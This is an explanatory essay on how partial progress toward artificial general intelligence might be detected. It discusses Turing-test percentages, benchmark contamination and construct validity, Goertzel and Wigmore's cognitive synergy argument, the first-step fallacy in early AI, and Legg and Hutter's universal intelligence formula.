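# Recognising partial progress toward artificial general intelligence

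## What a fraction of general intelligence could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches human cognitive ability across roughly its whole range. A narrow system is competent only at the tasks its developers built or trained it for. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not readily apply that skill to anything else. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, add Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it into insurance or call-centre work, whereas a person can start a new kind of job without such extensive alteration.

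According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Definitions still differ. Wang and Goertzel stress a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

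The choice among these bars matters a great deal in arguments over whether AGI has arrived, but less for a system one per cent of the way there, which falls short of all of them. Such a system may still have partial general intelligence, meaning some real part or degree of the ability without most of the rest. It is hard to say what that one per cent would consist of, and how an observer could distinguish such a system from a narrow one like Deep Blue.

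### Why a test for the finished thing gives no reading

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which, and otherwise fails. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) pointed out that the machines of their day were so far from passing that the test could offer researchers little guidance, and that almost nobody was working towards it. This is an extreme case of a floor effect, in which a test is so hard that weak systems all score near zero, which hides the differences between them.

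An obvious fix is to count how often a machine fools people and treat the percentage as a degree of intelligence. Jones and Bergen (2025) report such percentages in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes each, with students and online workers as interrogators. They tested three language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators took ELIZA for the human in 23% of its games and GPT-4o in 21%. They chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of games when the researchers instructed it to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and in 36% without that instruction.

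These figures make no sense as a scale of intelligence. On such a scale, a program from the 1960s would be as intelligent as GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 would become twice as intelligent when told to use slang. This is partly because the interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The score also depends on who is judging. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, paired answers that people and GPT-5 had written about the same short stories, and asked judges to pick out the human one. On a scale where zero means guessing, human judges scored 0.27 and GPT-5, judging the same kind of pairs, scored 2.01. A simple statistical model that used features such as typos and punctuation told the two sources apart with about 92% accuracy. So GPT-5 came close to passing with human judges but clearly failed with machine judges, on differences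 that have little to do with intelligence.

Turing is not entirely to blame for this. Practical contests began only in the early 1990s, as *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) recounts, and pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky never contemplated running one. Making a test for full general intelligence easier can simply make it easier to trick. The best-known contest, the Loebner competition, restricted the topics of conversation to make the test easier, but according to Legg and Hutter this made matters worse, because the most successful entrants concentrated even more on faking human fallibility.

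Graded scores are easy to find. In their survey, Legg and Hutter describe a proposal to replace the Turing test with text compression, because a system that predicts text well can store it in less space. The best programs of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, compared with about 1 for humans. Every system, however weak, gets a score this way. But Legg and Hutter also report doubts that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose intelligence. A score can be read as a fraction of general intelligence only if the whole is defined, and there are at least three ways to define it.

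### Three kinds of fraction

A fraction of general intelligence could mean weak ability across everything. In the 2000s, a company called Adaptive AI aimed for cognitive performance at about the level of a small mammal, reasoning that even a small mammal has many of the key abilities behind human intelligence, working together. Such a system would have low capability, meaning that it can do only easy tasks, but high generality, meaning that it does tasks of a given difficulty about equally well across different kinds. A university exam would be too hard to detect this, and would give the system about the same mark as a fly or a pocket calculator. A suitable test needs very easy tasks of many kinds and a scale that can measure very low ability. Legg and Hutter wanted a test that could apply even to a fly.

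A fraction could also mean that some faculties are present and others absent. Burnell and colleagues list ten: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. Recent language models fit this description fairly well. *A Definition of AGI* reports that they do well on knowledge but have severe deficits in storing long-term memories, though it reduces the profile to a single score, 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5.

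Measuring this kind of fraction takes a separate battery of tests for each faculty, with the results reported separately. Suppose one system scores 10% on each of the ten faculties and another scores 100% on one and zero on the rest. Both average 10%, but the first resembles the small mammal, while the second may be only a very good narrow system. Even an accurate profile doesn't show whether the missing parts can be added. Adams and colleagues cite a warning from the AI researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that an architecture that meets some of the requirements for AGI may not extend to the others while keeping what it has.

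The remaining possibility is a small general mechanism inside a large system that mostly memorises. For example, a program might store the answer to every sum of two two-digit numbers and also contain a crude routine for carrying digits that works one time in twenty. It scores 100% on two-digit sums, where the routine makes no visible difference. On ten-digit sums, the stored answers are useless and the score drops to 5%. The 5% is the interesting result because only the routine could have produced it.

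*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes a continuum in language models between reciting long passages word for word and reasoning from scratch. Its method estimates how sharply a model's error rises when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, shift in different directions. Averaged over many examples, the error rises less sharply in the directions that serve memorisation than in those that serve generalisation. A tester looking for a small general mechanism can therefore either set problems that cannot be solved from memory or look inside the system.

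A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. One that had memorised enough would pass an assortment of easy, familiar tasks and seem as intelligent as a clever mouse. It would also score well across the profile of faculties if the test batteries used published questions. Ten-digit sums would reveal its reliance on memory, but they would not show whether a system can perceive, plan or remember what happened yesterday.

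### False alarms and misses

An observer looking for partial general intelligence can mistake narrow success for general progress (a false alarm) or overlook real progress (a miss).

IQ tests can easily produce false alarms when given to computers. Legg and Hutter explain that these tests rely on the assumption that the test taker is not just a collection of special-purpose methods for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for humans, but a computer could have one program for number sequences, another for patterns in shapes and another for verbal analogies. It might earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. A system games a test when it passes by a method that works for that test and little else, whether or not anyone intended this. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the related complaint that bar exams and the SAT do not distinguish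 a system that regurgitates its training data from one that can learn flexibly.

Misses have been easier to overlook because a failed test rarely makes news. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested the same knowledge in different ways in 13 language models, all small by current standards. To test grammar, for instance, they used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They either asked a model in words which sentence was better or checked directly which one it gave a higher probability. The direct check generally gave higher scores, and two families of models did no better than chance when asked in words. Across four kinds of task, the gap between harder and easier formats tended to shrink as models grew. The effect of size on the gap was statistically significant in three of the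 four, and one model family mostly did not follow the pattern. An awkward format thus hides the most ability in the weakest systems, which are the ones to examine for a small fraction of general intelligence.

The easiest test format is not always the best choice. Choosing between fixed answers requires less precise knowledge than writing an answer out, and Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters* that multiple-choice questions are open to gaming. A format that misses fewer real abilities can therefore also credit a system with abilities it lacks.

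Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how the two errors trade off. Take a system with a 5% prior chance of being partly general. Suppose partly general systems pass a certain test 90% of the time, and narrow systems pass it 30% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is partly general becomes:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 0.045 / 0.330 ≈ 14%

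If 100 out of 2,000 systems are partly general, and 90 of those pass the test along with 570 of the 1,900 narrow ones, only about 14% of the systems that pass are partly general. If only 1% of the narrow systems pass, which is 19 instead of 570, that share rises to 90 out of 109, or about 83%.

The same prior gives these results for other tests:

| Partly general systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Chance of partial generality after a pass | Chance after a fail |
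|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 14% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| 90% | 1% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 45% | 1% | 70% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 1% | 10% | 5.0% |

If the test caught every real case, the probability that a passing system is a real case would rise only from 14% to 15%. With a test that misses more than half of the real cases but almost never passes a narrow system, that probability is 70%. The value of a pass therefore depends mainly on how rarely narrow systems pass. The bottom row shows the floor effect, where nearly every system fails and a failure leaves the 5% almost unchanged.

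The figures are invented, and the example simplifies by treating partial generality as something a system either has or lacks. It also treats the pass rate of narrow systems as fixed, though in practice it tends to rise. One cause is contamination, which occurs when a system's training data includes test items or close copies of them. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Performance dropped significantly on new questions of the same kind, probably because the old ones were in the models' training data. The standard defence is a held-out test, whose items the testers keep away from developers and out of training data. Burnell and colleagues recommend held-out tests for all ten of their faculties, and note that many good benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are fully public.

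Secrecy offers only limited protection, though. Bean and colleagues observe that when a benchmark becomes popular, developers keep whichever techniques improve the score, and over time those techniques become specific to that benchmark. This can happen without anyone cheating. A test that starts in the 1% row can move towards the 30% row, where a pass justifies only 14% confidence instead of 83%.

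The general issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers therefore have no good way of knowing which row of the table applies to many published scores.

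## The view that tests cannot show partial progress

Better tests might fix some of these problems, but some sceptics doubt that any test can show partial progress. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Jared Wigmore argue that a half-built general system would do badly on every test, so observers would miss the progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel warned that AI researchers kept mistaking early successes for the start of a path to full intelligence. Anyone who accepted both arguments in full would have no reason to keep testing, because the results could not help them decide whether to continue a project.

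### Why an unfinished general system might fail every test

In *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), Goertzel proposed entering AI systems in existing online school courses, along with a set of "AGI Preschool" tests for systems that control a body in the real world or a simulated one. Three years later he was less hopeful. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggest that the difficulty may come from general intelligence itself rather than from a lack of clever tests.

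Researchers have considered some practical tests. In the coffee test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to go into an average American house and make coffee, which includes finding the coffee and working out what the buttons on the coffee machine do. Other tests involve answering questions about a story, passing the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience, with or without written instructions.

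Researchers disagreed about all of these tests. Some thought a given test captured the crux of general intelligence, so only a system well on the way to AGI could pass. Others expected that a narrow program could pass it. According to Goertzel and Wigmore, the only way to find out is for many people to try hard to pass the test over a long period.

Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation starts from cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. In their example, there are ten critical components, which might include several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. A system with all ten has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything. They use the list of ten only as an illustration. Another design might need seven components and be crippled with five, or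 it might have no separate parts, only quantities that vary continuously.

Synergy alone wouldn't make testing hopeless, because a system with six components might still be better than anything else around. So Goertzel and Wigmore add a stronger premise. For any given task, they suppose, there is some much simpler system that does it much better than the six components would. They call the resulting hypothesis tricky cognitive synergy. ("Tricky" is their word for a property that depends sensitively on the details of how a system is put together.)

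Their reason is that a component of a general system has to interact with many other components as well as solve its own problems, which makes it more complicated and harder to build than one that works alone. They had found this with OpenCog, the general system they were developing, where integrating an AI process closely with the others usually took more work than preparing a similar process for use by itself.

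If all this is true, then whatever task the testers choose, some simple narrow program does it better than the unfinished general system. Suppose, for illustration, that each missing component cuts a system's score on the coffee test by two-thirds, and that a narrow coffee robot scores 40.

| System | Score on the coffee test |
|---|---|
| General system, 6 components | 1.2 |
| General system, 7 components | 3.7 |
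| General system, 8 components | 11 |
| General system, 9 components | 33 |
| General system, all 10 components | 100 |
| Narrow coffee robot | 40 |

The general system performs worse than the coffee robot until its last component is in place. An observer who compared them any earlier would think the coffee robot more promising, even though it will never do anything except make coffee.

Josh Jordan, commenting on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, asked why the Hutter Prize wouldn't solve the problem. The prize rewards text compression, so even small improvements show up in the score. Goertzel replied that the best way to make small improvements was to tweak the statistics in existing compressors, which he said would not lead anywhere interesting. He thought a human-like mind connected to a compressor would probably do really well, but he didn't see how the prize could evaluate anything in between.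 He had a similar view of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest, where he thought entrants made moderate progress by gaming the test and dramatic progress was really hard. He admitted that the whole discussion was "pretty qualitative and hand-wavy".

Later progress in language models has weakened the compression example. As developers made the models better at predicting text, and so in effect at compressing it, the models became useful for a wide range of other tasks. If language models have some part of general intelligence, then there was something in between.

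### How well the synergy argument holds up

The biggest gap in the argument is the phrase "for any given task". Even if every task has a narrow program that beats the unfinished general system, it is a different program each time. The coffee robot, for example, can't answer questions about a story. Suppose a test has ten such tasks, and the general system with eight components scores 11 on each, for a total of 110. A narrow program that scores 40 on one task and zero on the rest gets a total of only 40.

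Russell Wallace made the same basic point, that a test of general ability should combine many different tasks, in a mailing-list discussion that Goertzel copied under the post. Goertzel objected, in reply to another reader, that someone could bundle many specialised programs together. A bundle of ten narrow programs would score 400 on the ten tasks, and Goertzel expected a general system to score lower than that until it was rather advanced.

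But nobody can fill the box without knowing what the tasks are. In the comments on his own post, Goertzel suggested a test with many different kinds of tasks, not announced in advance, which the systems would have to learn as they went. He thought this had promise and might keep out both narrow systems and grab-bags, which makes it a possible way around the argument he had co-written. But he predicted that most AGI programs would score very poorly on such a test until they reached a critical level of completeness, and would then make a large jump. If he is right about the jump, even this test would reveal little about the early stages, though whether abilities really appear so suddenly is a separate question.

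The argument also relies on comparing the general system with a narrow one. In the table above, the general system's score triples with every new component, and its builders could see this if the test were fine enough to distinguish 1.2 from 3.7. An outsider who sees only the 3.7 can't tell whether it comes from a general system that is seven tenths complete or from a poor coffee-making robot. Goertzel also accepted that a team can measure progress within its own approach, as long as it has confidence in that approach. He considered it hard to find a measure that uses only the system's accomplishments and requires no knowledge of its internals.

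This is a problem because of the advice that Goertzel and Wigmore draw from the hypothesis. They write that two thirds of an AGI system may be as useless as two thirds of a human brain, so developers shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediate results. But if a project on the right path and one that will never work both fail every test for ten years, the failures can't count against either one, and a funder has no way to choose between them. Goertzel and Wigmore say they haven't proved anything. They also deny wanting to avoid tests, and say they would celebrate if anyone found a compelling measure.

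The synergy hypothesis would be easier to take seriously if it were tested in a way that could prove it wrong. If synergy is real, adding a component should make the existing components work better. A team could predict the size of this improvement before adding the component, and count it against the design if the improvement did not appear. This would at least distinguish projects with strong synergy from those that only use the idea to excuse poor results.

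Brain injuries provide a rough check on the ten-component picture. Tom Michael, a reader who works in neuropsychological assessment, liked the synergy idea because working memory needs several brain areas to work together, and damage to any of them can cause a deficit. But he also mentioned confabulation, in which a person sincerely reports false memories, as a rare symptom that damage to one very small area might cause. These examples fit the idea that some abilities need many parts. They don't suggest that losing a few parts removes nearly all ability, since the people Michael assesses can still take a battery of tests. However, an adult brain that has lost a part may behave differently from one that never had it.

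Broad language models seem like a better counterexample. GPT-4 had gaps in long-term memory and elsewhere, but it could translate, write essays, answer questions about stories and write computer programs. In the ten-component picture, a system missing so much should be able to do almost nothing. The evidence on narrow competitors is more mixed. A dedicated chess program still beats language models at chess, but it is hard to name a simpler program that is better at answering questions about an unfamiliar story, one of Goertzel and Wigmore's own examples.

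A defender of the hypothesis could reply that long-term memory isn't one of the critical components. They could also say that Goertzel and Wigmore were writing about general intelligence under limited computing resources, while developers train language models with enormous amounts of computing power. Or language models might be a gigantic grab-bag with no general intelligence in it, in which case their breadth isn't evidence about unfinished general systems. This last reply is hard to refute with test scores alone. But whoever makes it needs some other way to tell a grab-bag from a partly general system, and can't just assume that every broad system is a grab-bag.

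Language models are therefore evidence against the claim that an incomplete general system must be nearly useless, though they don't refute it. The weaker claim, that a narrow program can beat a more general one on a particular task, is clearly true, so the ranking on any single task is a poor guide to general progress.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus (1965) worried about the opposite mistake. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, he found that early, dramatic success was followed by sudden, unexpected difficulties throughout the young field of AI.

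Machine translation was his clearest case. Mechanical dictionaries, which converted words or groups of words one after another into another language, were easy to build, and the first appeared in 1954. Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation himself, wrote that the first year's progress gave many researchers a strong feeling that a working system was near. They had solved many problems, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), a revised edition of a 1972 book, reports that five government agencies spent about $20 million on this research over ten years. In 1966 a US government report concluded that there was no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any.

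The general mistake, called the first-step fallacy, is to infer from an early, limited success that the same path leads to the final goal. Bar-Hillel thought that people who commit it underestimate how hard the rest is. He said the step from not being able to do something at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the next step, to doing it well.

Dreyfus considered this too generous, because it assumes that researchers are going in the right direction. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early anthology of AI research, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, on this view, whoever first climbed a tree had already made progress on a trip to the moon. The climber does get closer to the moon, and a graph of his altitude would look encouraging until he reached the top of the tree. Useful machine translation did arrive decades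 later, but it came from programs that learned from large collections of text, not from better mechanical dictionaries.

Richard Loosemore, commenting on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, described a related danger that he called a "You Can't Get There From Here" trap. Two systems can perform similarly even though their designs are very different. If so, a team that keeps adjusting the worse system may never arrive at the better one, and nobody on the team will understand why progress has stopped.

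### The General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver (GPS) is a good case for examining the first-step fallacy because its makers were trying to build something general. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had already written the Logic Theorist, which in 1957 proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. They followed it with GPS two years later.

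According to UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program had a set of states, including a start and a goal, and a set of operators that change one state into another. It also had a procedure for identifying differences between states and a table of which operators might reduce which differences. GPS used a method called means-ends analysis, in which it compared the current state with the goal, chose an operator relevant to the difference, applied it and compared again.

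One problem GPS solved was the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. A state records who is on which bank and where the boat is, and the operators are the possible boat trips. An obvious measure of the difference from the goal is the number of people who still have to cross, but a solver can't reduce this number on every trip. In the standard solution, four people are across after five trips, and the sixth trip has to bring two of them back.

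In 1961 Newell and Simon compared the steps that GPS took with a record of a person thinking aloud, and found that the two matched to some extent. They called GPS "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. Dreyfus recounts that Simon soon became more enthusiastic and wrote that the mystery around "intuition" and "judgment" was beginning to dissolve.

GPS used the same loop of comparing states and choosing operators on every problem, but it needed specific knowledge about each new area. In the river puzzle, someone had to decide in advance that only the positions of the people and the boat matter, and that the weather and the width of the river don't. GPS left such decisions to people, although they are much of the work in solving a practical problem.

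GPS also couldn't handle large problems. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, pointed out in 1961 that trying all the available moves is feasible only for the simplest problems, because the number of possibilities grows too fast. Newell and his colleague George Ernst retired GPS in 1967. They wrote that it used up memory so quickly that it could solve only modest problems, and that conceptual difficulties would remain even on a larger computer.

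Dreyfus describes GPS as a dead end, which is a bit harsh. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) relates that Newell spent decades identifying and trying to overcome the inflexibility of his early programs, and that this work led to a more general system called Soar. So GPS was a useful first step in that Newell learned from its failures what to work on. Its successes were a much worse guide, since nobody could have learned from the river puzzle how far there was still to go.

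An example from the same period supports Goertzel and Wigmore. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in less than five minutes, without rules of thumb like those that Newell, Shaw and Simon had taken from human problem solvers. Wang's program would have done far better than the Logic Theorist on a test of theorem proving, even though Newell, Shaw and Simon were the ones trying to explain human thinking in general.

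### Computer chess

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. He had some grounds for optimism. The year before, a program from Los Alamos had played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board and beaten a weak player. Another program then played two "passable amateur games" on a full board.

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon said that their chess program was not yet fully debugged and that they couldn't say very much about its behaviour, but that it was good in the opening. Other people then made it sound better. In 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer the moves of a master game with the correct textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Dreyfus points out that the program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960.

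Chess programs search a tree of possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, the replies to those, and so on. The tree grows exponentially with the depth of the search. If each position has 30 legal moves, looking ahead by two moves for each player means considering 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, and looking ahead by three means considering 729 million. Programmers therefore used rules of thumb to cut off unpromising branches.

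MacHack, a program that Richard Greenblatt wrote in the 1960s, considered only moves that seemed plausible. Even so, it once examined 26,000 alternatives in fifteen minutes on a difficult tournament position, whereas a human player can consider only 100 or 200. Dreyfus concluded that people must be doing something else. He thought a good player sees the board as an organised pattern, notices a promising area, and only then counts out moves. He argued that chess programs would fail when there were too many possibilities to manage without this awareness.

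Dreyfus was wrong about this. Deep Blue used tree search to beat Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Dreyfus's claims about what machines couldn't do were generally weaker than his criticisms of AI researchers' inferences. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong.

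But chess is still a good example of the first-step fallacy. Many people thought the early programs were a step towards both a world champion and general intelligence, but they turned out to be a step only towards the former. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence. Instead, programmers reduced chess to the much simpler problem of searching a tree.

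Chess programs went from losing to a child to beating the world champion with almost no gain in generality. They could do this because chess has fixed rules, a definite goal and no hidden information. Many everyday problems have none of these features. Someone who wants to repair a friendship has no list of legal moves, and may not find out for months whether a particular move was good.

### What a passed test proves

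Roitblat objects to inferring general intelligence from a test. The inference starts from the premise that a system with general intelligence would pass, and concludes that a system that has passed must have general intelligence. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because something else could explain the pass. He writes that knowing the cookies are missing from the jar isn't enough to know who took them.

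One of his examples is a puzzle about a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover it? A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Both methods give the correct answer, but the colour argument also works immediately on a much larger board, where trying every arrangement would take far too long.

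A less artificial case is WinoGrande, a benchmark for common sense that grew out of an older set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In one of the older sentences, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. A reader understands that "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. Roitblat points out that a program might succeed without common sense, just because the word "fear" has a stronger statistical association with councilmen than with demonstrators. Ten different models scored above 85% on WinoGrande, and we can't tell from the scores how any of them did it.

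Roitblat is right about the logic, but the same objection applies to most of science. When an experiment produces the result a theory predicts, some other theory could have predicted it too. Scientists deal with this by looking for an experiment for which the theories predict different results. The larger chessboard is one such experiment. Passing a test can be strong evidence of general intelligence if narrow systems rarely pass, though it isn't proof. Roitblat calls for carefully constructed experiments to test whether a competence is general, but he doubts that any set of benchmarks with known answers could be enough.

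The plausibility of the alternative explanation also matters. Roitblat discusses ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. He suggests that developers could generate all the grids that fit the test's constraints and pay people to label them with the rules, so the model would only have to report their answers. But a grid can have 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours, which makes 10⁹⁰⁰ possible grids of that size alone. The constraints would have to eliminate almost all of these before anyone could start labelling, and applying them might take considerable intelligence.

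The first-step argument has a similar limit. Any approach that produces general intelligence must have a first success, and an approach that can't solve even toy problems probably isn't the right one. So an early success is some evidence that an approach is on the right path. In the 1960s it was weak evidence, because machine translation, theorem proving, problem solving and pattern recognition had all succeeded early and then run into trouble.

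Researchers can learn more from a first step if they measure how quickly the next steps become harder. For example, Ross Quillian wrote a program that stored the meanings of words in a network of links, but it contained definitions of only 50 to 60 words. Minsky estimated that this amounted to a few hundred facts, and that great intelligence would need a million. Dreyfus asked whether the database would grow linearly or exponentially as Quillian added words, and he could find no answer.

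The answer would have made an enormous difference. If the work grows in proportion to the number of words, going from 60 words to 6,000 takes 100 times as much work. If the work instead doubles with every additional 60 words, it takes 2⁹⁹ times as much, which is about 6 followed by 29 zeros. Quillian could have started to tell these cases apart with only 240 words, which would take four times the original work in the first case and eight times in the second.

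Minsky insisted that the narrowness of such programs "does not indicate lack of progress toward generality", because they were steps towards ways of handling knowledge. Goertzel and Wigmore made a similar argument four decades later. Dreyfus called Minsky's argument a new version of the first-step fallacy. Narrowness can't settle the disagreement, because a dead end and an unfinished general system may both be narrow.

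Loosemore thought it might help to look at how a system had acquired its skills. In a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, he wrote that he would be interested in a machine claimed to pass the coffee test only if it had a history of learning skills up to and including making coffee. He described this as a gut feeling that he couldn't make much more rigorous. Goertzel thought the idea was sensible but that people could game it too. A developer could program in the finished skill and make it appear gradually, as if the machine were growing up.

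This trick works only if the developer knows in advance which skill the machine will have to show. Testers could make the trick much harder by choosing the lessons themselves. After the machine had learned to make coffee, they might give it an hour with a pasta maker that nobody had mentioned. A hidden coffee routine would be little help with that. A machine that had really learned to try buttons and look in cupboards ought to make at least some progress toward making pasta.

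## The view that one scale can measure any degree of intelligence

Goertzel and Wigmore thought it was hard to find a measure that would use only a system's accomplishments and still register an unfinished general intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) had proposed such a measure four years before their post. The paper treats intelligence as a quantity that any system can have more or less of, from a program that acts at random to the best agent that is mathematically possible. On this view, a system with one per cent of general intelligence simply has a low score.

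### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one, defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a maze or a game of chess. On each turn the agent receives an observation and a numerical reward, and then chooses an action. Animal researchers use rewards in much the same way, giving a rat food when it does the right thing because they can't tell it what they want.

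The formula adds up the agent's rewards over every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |
| μ | An environment |
| Σ | The sum over all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| K(μ) | The environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine" (in effect, a programming language) |
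| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |

Kolmogorov complexity is low for a string of a trillion zeros, because a short program can print it with a loop, and high for a long random string, because the shortest way to produce it is usually to write it out.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter halve the weight of an environment for every additional bit of complexity. They defend this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. Test makers count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. If simple environments carry most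 of the weight, agents that assume simple rules will usually score higher.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the formula. This matters because different weights can change how the same agents rank.

To check whether the scale made sense at the low end, Legg and Hutter worked out how it would rank some very simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low, but above zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. A slightly better agent keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, and follows the table 90% of the time. It beats the random agent in almost every environment. But unlike an agent with a longer memory, it can't handle an environment that rewards the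 agent only for doing something different from last time, because it doesn't remember its own last action.

Another of their environments is a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times what it would have earned by resting on that turn. An agent that considers only the next reward will usually stay at the bottom, while one that plans two turns ahead will climb. Each agent in this series can do what the previous one could and more, so it scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, is at the top of the scale. It considers every possible environment and chooses the action that is best on average across them.

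Deep Blue ranks below the agent with the table. Chess takes many bits to describe, so even perfect play adds very little to the score, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. This ranking is what one would want from a measure of general intelligence. But the formula doesn't always favour the broader agent, as an example with three environments shows.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Broad agent's reward |
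|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 0.031 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 0.001 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.25** | **0.14** |

The specialist is perfect in the simplest environment and useless in the others, but it scores higher than an agent that does fairly well in all three. The broad agent would need about 89% of the available reward in every environment to match it. An agent that was perfect in both of the harder environments and useless in the simplest one would score only 0.03. Deep Blue scores low because its speciality is complicated, but a narrow system with a simple enough speciality could score very high.

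The full formula covers infinitely many environments instead of three, but this may not help much. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. All the others, including all the interesting ones, would share the remaining 5%. They note that a genius who wasn't very good at simple things would score badly.

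### Turning the formula into a test

Nobody can calculate the formula's value exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition, not a test, and suggest estimating its value by generating random programs and using them as environments.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test and called it the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or Algorithmic IQ. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, after adding a ninth that produces random numbers. On each turn, the program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs a reward and the next observation. A very short program might just copy the agent's latest action into the reward, so that one action always earns the highest reward.

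The programs are generated at random, and each additional bit of length makes a program half as likely to come up. This weights the environments without anyone having to calculate their complexity. The agent's Algorithmic IQ is its average reward, on a scale from −100 to +100. Legg and Veness ran every program twice, once with all the rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random should score zero.

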